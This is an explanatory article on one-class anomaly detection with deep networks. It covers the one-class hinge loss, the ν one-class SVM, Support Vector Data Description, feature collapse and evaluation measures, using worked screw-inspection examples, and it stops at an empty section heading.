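# One-class hinge-loss training for anomaly detection in deep networks, and the use of samples known to be irrelevant

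## What it means to detect an unfamiliar input

Anomaly detection is finding inputs that depart from what a system treats as normal. Banks use it to catch fraudulent payments, network operators to catch intruders, hospitals to identify diseased tissue, and factories to remove damaged products. Nearly all of these users have plenty of normal data but few examples of anomalies, and those examples rarely cover everything that could go wrong. So most methods learn what normal data look like and flag whatever deviates.

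One-class classification is the simplest version of this idea. The training set contains examples of only one class, the normal class, and the method learns a boundary between that class and everything else. A deep neural network has to learn useful features of the data as well as the boundary. Both are hard to learn from normal examples alone, so some researchers also use samples they know to be irrelevant.

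A factory might use a camera above a conveyor belt to inspect screws. The training data are photographs of good screws, and scratched screws are the anomalies. The factory also makes bottles, so it has many pictures of bottles, which show neither a good screw nor a scratched one. *DOC3* (Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres, 2023), a paper on training deep one-class detectors, uses almost the same example and calls the pictures of other products Universum samples.

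*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives a more exact, probabilistic definition. It writes p⁺(x) for the probability density of normal data at an input x, and counts x as an anomaly when p⁺(x) ≤ τ for some small threshold τ. The region where p⁺(x) is above zero is the support of the normal data, which can be useless as a boundary. The standard normal distribution, for example, has the entire number line as its support, yet about 95% of its probability lies between −1.96 and 1.96. A detector therefore usually aims for the smallest region that holds a share 1 − α of the normal data. With α = 0.05, a perfect version of the screw detector would still flag one good screw in twenty. Anomalies can lie anywhere in the space of possible inputs, but the approach assumes that normal data are concentrated in a small, bounded part of it.

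Closeness in raw pixels does not reliably show whether an image belongs to that region, because rotating a good screw changes thousands of pixels while a hairline scratch changes very few. A detector therefore works on a feature map φ(x), a vector that a network or a fixed mathematical function computes from the image. The simplest design computes a single score as a weighted sum of the features, f(x) = wᵀφ(x).

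### Anomaly, novelty, out-of-distribution

Researchers use several names for unfamiliar inputs, and not consistently. Some separate anomalies from outliers and novelties, and Ruff and colleagues explain the difference with cats. If cats are normal, a dog is an anomaly, a rare breed of cat is an outlier and a newly bred cat is a novelty. On the screw line, a scratched screw is an anomaly because something other than the normal process, such as a worn tool, produced the scratch. A good screw at the far edge of its tolerances is an outlier. A new model of screw that the plant starts making next month is a novelty, which calls for updating the detector. Ruff and colleagues then drop the distinction, arguing that the methods for finding all three are essentially the same.

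An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a distribution other than the one that produced the training data. That definition covers almost any change, but research on OOD detection developed around classifiers with many classes and usually uses the term more narrowly. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard task as classifying images from familiar categories while rejecting images from categories absent in training. Anomaly detection instead treats all normal data as a single class. It also covers surface changes, such as a scratch on a screw, whereas novelty detection in the strict sense concerns only new categories. A later survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), adds that anomaly detectors typically learn from normal samples alone, while OOD detectors learn from labelled categories.

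In practice, the terms overlap. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) notes that some studies use anomaly, outlier, novelty and OOD interchangeably. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), which looks for tissue damage in microscope slides, treats the search for previously unseen anomalies as OOD detection. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats one-class classification as a special case of open-set recognition with only one known class. Open-set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into known classes and rejecting those that belong to unknown ones.

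Treating "anomaly" and "out-of-distribution" (OOD) as synonyms usually does no harm, since a scratched screw is both for a detector trained only on good screws. But an input can be one without being the other. A good screw under a new lamp is OOD because the images have changed, though the plant would still want to accept it. If a few scratched screws slipped into the training set unnoticed, scratched screws belong to the training distribution but are still anomalies. It helps to use "anomaly" for an input that the detector should flag because it does not come from the normal class, and "OOD" for an input that does not come from the training distribution.

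### Why an ordinary classifier is not enough

One might hope to avoid all this with a standard classifier. The plant could train a network to sort photographs into screws, nuts and washers, and treat low confidence as the sign of a foreign object. The trouble starts with how such a network computes confidence. It produces one number f_k(x) for each class k and converts these into shares with the softmax function:

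confidence in class k = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_r exp(f_r(x))

The shares add up to one whatever the picture shows, so the function only compares the classes with each other. If a bottle gets the numbers 8, 2 and 1 for screw, nut and washer, the confidence in "screw" is 99.7%. The numbers −2, −8 and −9 give the same 99.7%, even though all three are low.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of network approaches full confidence in its prediction as an input is scaled farther and farther from the training data. A ReLU network is built from units that output max(0, t). It divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided convex regions, and within each region its outputs are a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by a larger and larger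 factor, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on each class output changes at a constant rate, so the class with the largest slope eventually leads by a margin that grows without limit, and the softmax confidence in that class tends to 100%. The result holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical slopes within a region, which is a very weak condition.

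The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to photographs, whose pixel values are bounded. The same paper's measurements are more relevant to them. A classifier for the ten animal and vehicle classes of CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on smoothed random noise. Rescaling the outputs after training does not prevent high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also tried retraining the network to be uncertain on noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. Average confidence then fell to 10.0% on noise, which is an even split over ten classes, and to 26.3% on house numbers. It stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100, which contains everyday photographs from other categories.

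*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers a stronger guarantee. It adds an extra class to the network and proves that this keeps confidence in the original classes from becoming arbitrarily high far from the training data. This is an improvement for bizarre inputs, but neither result applies much to a scratched screw, which is not far from the training data in this sense.

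The alternative is to model the normal class itself. Density methods estimate p⁺(x) and flag inputs where it is low. Ruff and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of data, because a full density gives a boundary for every possible level α when the detector needs only one. Reconstruction methods compress each image and rebuild it. A network trained on good screws should rebuild scratched ones badly, but sometimes it rebuilds them well. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, warns of this failure when the learned representation generalises too far. Distance methods measure how far an input lies from the training samples, often in feature space. One-class classification learns the boundary of a single region directly, without estimating a density. The one-class hinge loss does this by penalising normal training samples that score below 1. The typical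 weakness of one-class classification is a boundary that is too loose and leaves anomalies inside.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Detectors in every family usually compute a score and compare it with a threshold to reach a decision. Here, a higher score means "more normal", though some papers reverse the sign. The false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of anomalies that it accepts. Raising the threshold lowers the miss rate but increases false alarms. A high threshold suits medical diagnosis, where a missed case is harmful, but can be a nuisance in a system that monitors a constant stream of data.

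Six made-up scores illustrate how the usual measures work. Three good screws score 1.4, 1.1 and 0.8, and three scratched ones score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

| Accept when the score is at least | False alarm rate | Miss rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.50 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of flagged screws that are scratched, and recall is the share of scratched screws that the detector flags, or one minus the miss rate. At a threshold of 1.0, the detector flags four screws, including all three scratched ones, so precision is 3/4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.86. F1 depends on the threshold and on how rare anomalies are in the test set.

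AUC, the area under the ROC curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots correct acceptances of normal inputs against misses as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the probability that a random normal input gets a more normal score than a random anomaly. Three good and three scratched screws make nine pairs of one good and one scratched screw. The good screws at 1.4 and 1.1 score higher than all three scratched ones, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. The good screw at 0.8 scores higher than the scratched ones at 0.6 and 0.3 but lower than the one at 0.9, which adds two more. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 89%, compared with 50% for chance.

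Calculating the AUC neither uses a threshold nor produces one. Subtracting 1 from all six scores keeps their order, so the AUC is still 89%, but the rule "accept at 1 or above" then rejects every good screw, since the best of them now scores 0.4. Adding 1 instead also leaves the AUC at 89%, but the same rule then accepts every scratched screw. The plant could choose a threshold from a fresh batch of good screws, for example one that accepts 95% of them. That controls false alarms but gives no information about the miss rate, which nobody can measure without some anomalies.

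Another common figure, the false positive rate at 95% detection, describes one point on the curve. Its name is ambiguous because either normal inputs or anomalies can count as "positive". In the convention that Yang and colleagues describe, normal inputs are positive, so a false positive is an anomaly that the detector accepts, and the figure is the miss rate at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs. If anomalies are positive instead, the figure is the false alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of anomalies. Under the first convention, the six-screw detector has to accept all three good screws to reach 95%. Its threshold can therefore be no higher than 0.8, so it also accepts the scratched screw, which scores 0.9, and its false positive rate is at least 1/3.

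This measure can look much worse than AUC on the same scores. When Hein and colleagues used the confidence of their ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier to detect house numbers, the AUC was 85.0%, but at the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the classifier also accepted 78.3% of the house numbers. This is a good reason to report several measures together, as *OOD-RL-Bench* still requires in 2026.

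### How researchers test one-class detectors

Researchers often test anomaly detectors on ordinary labelled images, treating some classes as anomalies. In the one-vs-rest test, they pick one class of CIFAR-10, such as aeroplanes, and train the detector only on images from that class. They then score test images from all ten classes, count the other nine classes as anomalies and compute the AUC. Repeating this with each class as the normal one gives ten results.

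Three image collections come up often. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes of equal size, including birds, ships and trucks. Fashion-MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, showing ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags from the retailer Zalando. MVTec AD (Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues, 2019) was introduced for industrial inspection and holds 5,354 high-resolution colour images of objects and textures. Its training images show defect-free items, and its test images show a mix of good and defective ones.

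One-vs-rest tests are easy to run and repeat, but they do not closely resemble the screw line. Their anomalies are whole other categories, and spotting a scratch requires a different skill from telling a frog from an aeroplane. Nine in ten test images are anomalies, whereas defects should be rare in a working factory. This proportion affects F1 but not AUC. MVTec AD is much closer to the screw line, since it includes images of real screws and its test images show more than 70 types of defect, including scratches and dents. However, its samples are small. For carpet, one of the textures, Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres list 280 training images and a test set of 28 good and 89 defective pieces, so misclassifying one more good piece raises the false alarm rate by 3.6 percentage points.

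## The one-class hinge loss and the region it accepts

Suppose the feature map φ is fixed, so each photograph of a screw has a known feature vector φ(x). Training a one-class detector then means choosing the weight vector w in the score f(x) = wᵀφ(x) and the threshold above which the detector accepts a sample. Because the training data contains only normal samples, there is no second class to separate them from. Most methods in this section instead separate them from the origin, where all features are zero.

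### The ν one-class support vector machine

A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary and leaves the widest possible gap on either side. Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, extended it to unlabelled data. In the technical report of the same title, Platt and colleagues describe the aim as finding a simple region that a new sample from the same distribution will miss with at most some probability ν, which the user chooses in advance between 0 and 1. For n training samples, the method solves this problem:

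minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ

subject to wᵀφ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every sample i

The model accepts an input x when its score wᵀφ(x) is at least the threshold ρ. The slack variable ξᵢ is the amount by which sample i falls short of ρ, or zero if it reaches ρ. The feature vectors that score exactly ρ form a hyperplane at distance ρ/‖w‖ from the origin. Minimising −ρ raises the threshold and minimising ½‖w‖² shortens the weight vector, so both terms move the hyperplane away from the origin and into the data. The slack term has the opposite effect, because it adds a penalty for every normal sample on the origin's side.

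The parameter ν limits the fraction of training samples that fall below the threshold ρ. Raising ρ by a tiny amount ε subtracts ε from the objective but adds ε/(νn) for each training sample below the threshold. The objective therefore decreases overall as long as fewer than νn samples lie below. With 200 photographs of good screws and ν = 0.05, at most ten photographs fall below the optimal threshold.

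The exact statement uses the form of the solution. At the optimum, w is a weighted sum of the training feature vectors. The weights add up to one, and none exceeds 1/(νn). A sample above the threshold has weight zero, and a sample below it has the maximum weight. Samples with non-zero weight are the support vectors. At most νn samples can have the maximum weight without the total exceeding one, and at least νn samples need some weight for the total to reach one. This gives

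share of training samples rejected ≤ ν ≤ share of training samples that are support vectors.

At ν = 1, every weight equals 1/n, so w is the average of the training feature vectors and the score is an input's average similarity to the training data. With a suitable measure of similarity, this score is a standard density estimate. As ν approaches 0, the penalty on slack grows so large that the method rejects no training sample, provided that some hyperplane can separate all of them from the origin.

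The inequality applies only to the training samples. Showing that the detector will flag at most 5% of next month's good screws requires a separate argument about generalization.

### Fixing the threshold at 1

Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres use a simpler objective, which drops ρ and fixes the threshold at 1:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − wᵀφ(xᵢ))

The second term is the one-class hinge loss. A normal sample that scores 1 or more adds nothing to it, and one that scores 0.7 adds 0.3. If this were the only term, any w that gave every normal sample a score of at least 1 would be optimal. Such a w could be very long, and because the boundary lies at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the origin, the detector would then accept almost everything on the data's side of the origin. The first term prevents this by favouring short weight vectors, which move the boundary outwards. On its own, it would give w = 0,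 and the detector would reject every input. The constant C sets the balance between the two terms, and a larger C increases the penalty for leaving a normal sample outside.

An ordinary support vector machine usually has an adjustable constant b in its score, wᵀφ(x) + b. This constant would make a one-class detector useless, because setting w = 0 and b = 1 gives every input a score of 1, so the loss is zero and the detector accepts everything. Without b, the score at the origin is zero for any w, so the detector always rejects the origin.

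The origin is therefore a stand-in for the missing second class. Krell and Wöhrle (2015), in *New one-class classifiers based on the origin separation approach*, describe the one-class machine as an ordinary support vector machine trained with one added sample at the origin as the second class. They point out that earlier proofs of this connection covered only the case without slack. Even in that case, the two boundaries are parallel but different. If the normal samples have one feature each, with values 1, 2 and 4, the ordinary machine's boundary is at 0.5, halfway between the origin and the nearest sample, while the one-class machine's boundary is at 1, on the sample itself.

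The origin is a sensible stand-in only when the normal features lie mostly on one side of it. If two normal samples have features −1 and 1, any w that raises one score lowers the other by the same amount. The best hinge solution is then w = 0, and the detector rejects every sample, including these two.

### From a hinge solution to a ν solution

Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres give two reasons for using the hinge form. It has the same form as the loss of an ordinary two-class machine, so standard software can minimise it. It also yields a solution to the ν problem, which they prove in Proposition 1 by comparing the conditions that hold at the two optima.

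In the hinge problem, each training sample has a multiplier αᵢ between 0 and C, and w = Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ). The multiplier is 0 if the sample scores above 1, C if it scores below 1, and any value from 0 to C if it scores exactly 1. The ν problem has the same conditions, except that the threshold is ρ instead of 1, the upper limit on each multiplier is 1/(νn) instead of C, and the multipliers must add up to 1.

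Only that last condition needs work, and rescaling takes care of it. Let δ = 1/Σᵢ αᵢ and multiply everything in the hinge solution by δ. The new multipliers δαᵢ add up to one, the weight vector becomes δw, the threshold becomes δ, and the largest possible multiplier becomes Cδ. All the conditions of the ν problem now hold with

ρ = δ and ν = 1/(Cnδ).

Both problems are convex, so a point that meets these conditions is a global minimum. The two detectors make identical decisions, since δwᵀφ(x) ≥ δ exactly when wᵀφ(x) ≥ 1. Dividing by Σᵢ αᵢ is safe because the multipliers cannot all be zero. If they were, w would be zero and every sample would score 0, but any sample that scores below 1 must have a multiplier of C.

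Substituting for δ gives ν = Σᵢ αᵢ/(Cn), which is the average multiplier as a fraction of its maximum. A rejected sample counts as 1 in this average, a sample well inside the region counts as 0, and a sample on the boundary counts as a value between 0 and 1. So ν again lies between the share of rejected samples and the share of support vectors.

The proposition covers only converting a hinge solution to a ν solution. The same rescaling works in reverse when ρ is positive, because dividing the ν solution by ρ gives a hinge solution with C = 1/(νnρ). The reverse conversion can fail when ρ is zero. For the features −1 and 1 and any ν below 1, the ν problem gives w = 0 and ρ = 0. Its rule accepts every input, because 0 ≥ 0, whereas the hinge detector on the same data rejects every input.

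Despite the equivalence, C is also harder to choose than ν. A plant willing to have the detector reject at most 5% of its training screws can set ν = 0.05 directly. With the hinge form, δ depends on the solution, so the plant has to pick a C and train the detector before it can find out which ν that C corresponds to. For their plain hinge detectors on CIFAR-10, Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres selected values of C from 0.5 for classes such as cats to 500 for trucks, and a reader can't tell from either value what share of the training images the detector rejects.

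### A worked example with three samples

Take three normal samples with the single features 1, 2 and 4, and set C = 0.2. The weight w is now one number, and for positive w the detector accepts every feature of at least 1/w. The objective is

½w² + 0.2 × [max(0, 1 − w) + max(0, 1 − 2w) + max(0, 1 − 4w)].

| w | Accepts features from | ½w² | Hinge loss × 0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.031 | 0.250 | 0.281 |
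| 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.080 | 0.160 | 0.240 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.225 |
| 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.180 | 0.080 | 0.260 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

The objective has its minimum at w = 0.5, where it has a kink. Just below 0.5, the samples at 1 and 2 both score under 1, and the slope is w − 0.2 × (1 + 2) = w − 0.6, which is negative. Just above 0.5, only the sample at 1 scores under 1, so the slope is w − 0.2, which is positive. At w = 0.5, the three samples score 0.5, 1 and 2, and the detector accepts features of 2 or more.

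The sample at 1 scores below the threshold, so its multiplier is the maximum, 0.2. The sample at 4 scores above it, so its multiplier is 0. The sample at 2 is on the boundary, and its multiplier comes from the condition w = Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ). This gives 0.5 = 0.2 × 1 + 2α, so α = 0.15. The multipliers add up to 0.35, so δ = 1/0.35 ≈ 2.86 and ν = 0.35/(0.2 × 3) ≈ 0.58. This value of ν lies between the rejected share, 1/3, and the share of support vectors, 2/3, as it should. The matching ν solution has a weight of about 1.43 and a threshold of about 2.86, so its boundary is also at 2.

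Other values of C move the boundary a long way.

| C | w | Accepts features from | Training samples rejected | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 7.14 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 of 3 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 of 3 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none | 0.33 |

At C = 0.02, the detector rejects all its training data. The hinge loss has so little weight that the optimum is a very short w, and even the sample at 4 scores only 0.56.

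The detector's decisions also depend on the units of measurement. Suppose the features are lengths in centimetres and the plant switches to millimetres, so they become 10, 20 and 40. With C still at 0.2, the best weight is 0.1 and the boundary is at 10 millimetres, or 1 centimetre. The detector now accepts all three samples, although the screws have not changed. Multiplying every feature by s has the same effect on the decisions as multiplying C by s², so a value of C means little without the scale of the features. The ν problem avoids this because its threshold ρ adjusts to the new scale, leaving the decisions unchanged. This dependence on scale is a practical concern for deep networks because they can change the scale of their own features during training.

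### The accepted region has no far side

With C = 0.2, the detector in the example accepts every feature from 2 upwards, including 1,000, even though it trained only on 1, 2 and 4. A feature of 1,000 scores 500, far above the training samples, so the detector ranks it as more normal than any of them. Changing the threshold does not help, because any threshold high enough to reject 1,000 also rejects all three training samples.

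In higher dimensions the accepted region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a hyperplane. It is bounded only on the side facing the origin. If w = (0.5, 0), the feature vectors (4, 0) and (4, 300) both score 2, because the second feature has zero weight. The detector catches an anomaly only if its feature vector does not extend far enough in the direction of w.

The objective does not discourage this. The hinge loss is zero for any score above 1, and the term ½‖w‖² moves only the boundary that faces the origin. Hein and colleagues' result on ReLU networks suggests how such inputs could arise in practice. If the one-class score is an output of such a network and comes to rise at a constant rate as the input is scaled up, it eventually passes 1 and keeps rising.

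### Support Vector Data Description

A ball has a boundary in every direction. Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, fit one around the training data, on the principle that a good description covers all the target data and includes no superfluous space. With a centre c and a radius R, and with the same cost for slack as in the ν machine, the problem is

minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ

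subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every sample i

The detector accepts an input when its feature vector lies in the ball of radius R around c. The first term shrinks the ball, and the slack term keeps most of the training samples inside. For the features 1, 2 and 4 and the same ν of about 0.58, the best ball has centre 2.5 and radius 1.5. The detector therefore accepts everything from 1 to 4, including the sample at 1 that the half-space rejected, and rejects 1,000.

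A ball fits elongated data poorly. If normal features form a strip ten units long and a fraction of a unit wide, a ball that covers the strip has a radius of about five and is mostly empty. A point four units to the side of the strip's middle would pass as normal. Tax and Duin offer two remedies. Replacing the plain features with a kernel lets the boundary follow the data more closely, and negative examples, where available, can tighten it.

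*Towards Convexity in Anomaly Detection* (2024) lists a family of ball methods, including a 1995 method for minimising a ball's volume, a 2009 small-sphere, large-margin machine, and a 2014 convexified version of Support Vector Data Description. Convexity is an issue because the constraint above is not convex in R. Solving for R² instead makes it convex.

### When the ball and the half-space coincide

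A kernel K(x, x′) is a function that computes the inner product φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) from two inputs without writing out their feature vectors. Since w is a weighted sum of training feature vectors, the score becomes f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(xᵢ, x), a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the support vectors. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which is K(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2) in one dimension with width 1.

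The Gaussian kernel depends only on the difference x − x′. For any such kernel, the ball and the half-space give the same detector, as Schölkopf and colleagues observed. The reason is that K(x, x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x) is the squared length of a feature vector, and x − x is zero for every input. All feature vectors therefore have the same squared length, which we can call k₀, and they all lie on the surface of one sphere around the origin. Expanding the squared distance to the centre of the ball gives

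‖φ(x) − c‖² = k₀ − 2cᵀφ(x) + ‖c‖².

Only the middle term depends on x. The distance is at most R exactly when cᵀφ(x) ≥ ½(k₀ + ‖c‖² − R²), and this is the rule of a half-space with w = c and with the right-hand side as ρ. The objectives match too. Solving for R² gives k₀ + ‖w‖² − 2ρ, and each slack variable of the ball is twice that of the half-space. The ball's objective then becomes

k₀ + 2 × [½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ],

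which is twice the objective of the ν machine plus a constant, so the same w and ρ minimise both. Geometrically, a plane that slices through a sphere cuts off a cap of its surface, and a suitable ball covers exactly the same cap.

This also removes the far-side problem for the Gaussian kernel. Training the hinge detector with this kernel and C = 1 on the raw inputs 1, 2 and 4 gives multipliers of about 0.73, 0.43 and 0.93, and all three samples score exactly 1.

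| Input | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | reject |
| 1.5 | 1.06 | accept |
| 3 | 0.93 | reject |
| 3.7 | 1.01 | accept |
| 4.5 | 0.84 | reject |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | reject |

The accepted region now consists of two short intervals, one from 1 to 2 and one from about 3.5 to 4. The detector even rejects the gap around 3, where it had no training data. In feature space the region is still a half-space, but every feature vector has length 1, so none lies far inside it.

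Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres say that the two formulations give equivalent decisions "most of the time", and conclude that most of their improvements to the hinge loss should carry over to ball methods. This is too generous for deep networks, because the argument above holds only when the feature vectors have equal length. An ordinary network produces vectors of varying length, like the plain features 1, 2 and 4. Rescaling each feature vector to length 1 before the final score would fix this. Without that step, the hinge detector and the ball detector can disagree on the same features, and a far-off feature vector can still get the highest score.

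## Training the network's features together with the boundary

The calculations above kept the feature map φ fixed and adjusted only the weight vector and the threshold. For photographs, nobody knows a good φ in advance. One solution is to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and rebuilds it, and to run a one-class support vector machine on the compressed features. Chalapathy, Menon and Chawla (2018), in *Anomaly Detection using One-Class Neural Networks*, object that the support vector machine then has no influence on which features the autoencoder learns. For example, an autoencoder trained on screws might record the lighting in detail and ignore scratches, because they cover only a few pixels.

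The alternative is to train the network with the one-class loss too. The features become φ(x; W), where W are the network's weights, and training adjusts W together with the boundary. The optimization problem is then no longer convex, so the result can depend on the starting weights. A bigger difficulty is that training can reduce the loss by changing the features of every input, even if this doesn't help distinguish normal inputs from anomalies.

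### The deep objectives

Deep SVDD, which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep One-Class Classification*, applies the ball method to learned features. Its plain version solves

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

The centre c is a point chosen before training, and ‖Wₗ‖² is the sum of the squared weights in layer l. The first term pulls the features of all normal samples towards c, and the second, called weight decay, keeps the weights small. An input's anomaly score is its squared distance from c. The soft-boundary version adds a radius R:

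minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² − R²) + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

Training alternates between updating the weights for a few rounds and recomputing R from the current distances. As before, ν limits the share of training samples that lie outside the boundary.

The ν one-class support vector machine has a deep version as well:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ max(0, ρ − wᵀφ(xᵢ; W)) − ρ

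The one-class neural network of Chalapathy and colleagues follows this pattern, so the one-class objective shapes the hidden layer directly.

Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres keep the threshold at 1 and call the result DOC, for deep one-class classification:

minimise λ(‖w‖² + Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²) + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − wᵀφ(xᵢ; W)), with λ = 1/(2C)

When the features are trained too, fixing the threshold has an advantage it lacked with fixed features, because it keeps the objective from falling without limit. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers and no bias terms (constants that a layer can add to its output), doubling all the weights, including w, multiplies every score by eight but the penalty on the weights by only four. If some choice of weights gives every normal sample a positive score, the objective of the ν version can fall without limit, because ρ can rise along with the scores and the term −ρ eventually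 outweighs the penalty as the weights grow. In DOC, raising a score above 1 does not reduce the hinge loss further, and the objective can never fall below zero.

### How features collapse

Feature collapse occurs when the network maps every image to the same feature vector c, whether the image shows a good screw, a scratched one or a bottle. Any w with wᵀc ≥ 1 then gives zero hinge loss on all the training data. The detector accepts every input, and its AUC is 50% because all scores are equal.

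The shortest w that satisfies wᵀc ≥ 1 is c/‖c‖², which has length 1/‖c‖. Larger features therefore allow a smaller w:

| Length of c | Length of w | ½‖w‖² | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0 |

If the penalty covers only w, a collapsed network can bring the objective arbitrarily close to zero by enlarging its features. A useful network can do the same, so minimizing the objective does not favor the useful one.

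Bias terms make collapse easy. A layer with a bias computes σ(Wₗz + bₗ), where z is its input and σ is its activation function, such as the ReLU. If Wₗ is zero, the output is σ(bₗ) for every image. When the penalty covers weights but not biases, this layer adds nothing to the penalty, and a large bias can give the final features a large enough norm to make the hinge loss zero. Making the features depend on the image again would then only increase the objective.

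Ruff and colleagues call the corresponding failure of the ball method hypersphere collapse, because the radius shrinks to zero. They prove that bias terms allow it and identify two other causes. The first is a centre that training can move. If all weights are zero and there are no biases, every image has the feature vector zero, and training can move the centre to zero as well. The second is a bounded activation function, such as the sigmoid, whose output stays between 0 and 1. For example, if every image has a brightness between 0.1 and 1, a sigmoid unit that multiplies brightness by 100 outputs between 0.99995 and 1. The next layer can use this nearly constant value as a bias.

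The hinge loss partly protects against the first of these failures. All-zero features give every normal sample a score of 0 and a loss of 1, so a hinge detector that collapses to a single feature vector can reach a low loss only if that vector is away from the origin.

Collapse is hard to detect from the training loss, because a collapsed network has a very low loss. The guarantee for ν does not help either, because a fully collapsed soft-boundary network has no training samples outside the ball, which keeps the rejected share below ν.

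### What the remedies leave open

Ruff and colleagues remove all bias terms, use activation functions without a non-zero bound, and fix the centre at the network's average output on some training data before one-class training. They also start from the weights of a trained autoencoder, so the features already carry information about the images. Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres remove the biases from their convolution layers, penalise the weights of the whole network and use batch normalization without learned parameters. They give no reason for the bias and normalization settings, but both remove known causes of collapse.

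A ReLU network without biases maps an all-zero image to zero, so it cannot give every possible input the same non-zero features. It can still rely on a trivial property that all normal images share. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every photograph of a good screw has an average brightness of at least 0.3. The score

f(x) = average brightness of x / 0.3

is then at least 1 on all the training data. The hinge loss is zero, and the detector accepts any photograph that is bright enough. The score is not constant, but it is useless for finding scratches. Fixing the centre in Deep SVDD has a similar limitation. It rules out the all-zero solution, but a network can still map nearly all realistic images close to the chosen point.

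Batch normalization shifts and rescales each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch of training samples. The standard version then multiplies the feature by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Removing both prevents the network from producing a constant by setting the scale to zero and keeping a non-zero shift. The normalized layer then has to vary over the training data, but later layers can average out most of the variation. If 128 normalized features are independent and normally distributed, the average of their ReLU outputs is about 0.40, with a standard deviation of only 0.05 from image to image, which is close to a constant bias.

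Normalizing the final features directly before the hinge score would not work either. Their batch average would be zero, so for any w the average score would be zero and the average hinge loss at least 1. The best choice would be w = 0, which rejects everything.

Weight decay penalises the large weights that would let the network enlarge its features without limit. However, it penalises all large weights, and a collapsed network may need fewer of them than a useful one. Ruff and colleagues set its coefficient to only 10⁻⁶ in their experiments.

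Measurements by Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres suggest that a network can come close to collapse even with such precautions. They trained plain hinge detectors on four textures from MVTec AD and compared the features of normal training images with those of random noise. Their measure is equivalent to a length-weighted average of the squared cosine between the two sets of feature vectors, and it reaches 100% when all the vectors lie along one line. It was 70% to 74% for raw pixels and 99.3% to 99.9% for the learned features. The vectors could still differ in length, so this does not prove complete collapse. But the average AUC for detecting defects was 81.1% on carpet, about 62% to 63% on leather and tile, and 40.6% on wood, worse than chance.

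Other remedies add a second term to the loss. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (Chong, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) proposes two such terms for Deep SVDD. The first uses injected random noise, and the second penalises features whose variance within a batch becomes too small. The second forces the features to vary, but they could vary with the lighting instead of the condition of the screw.

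Perera and Patel (2018), in *Learning Deep Features for One-Class Classification*, give the network a second task. Their method is also called DOC, but it is unrelated to the hinge detector. One loss makes the features of the normal class compact, and another trains the same features to classify a separate labelled dataset, a task that a collapsed network would fail. The method needs a large labelled dataset, and the features that distinguish its categories may not be the ones that reveal a scratch.

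### DROCC: generating anomalies near normal data

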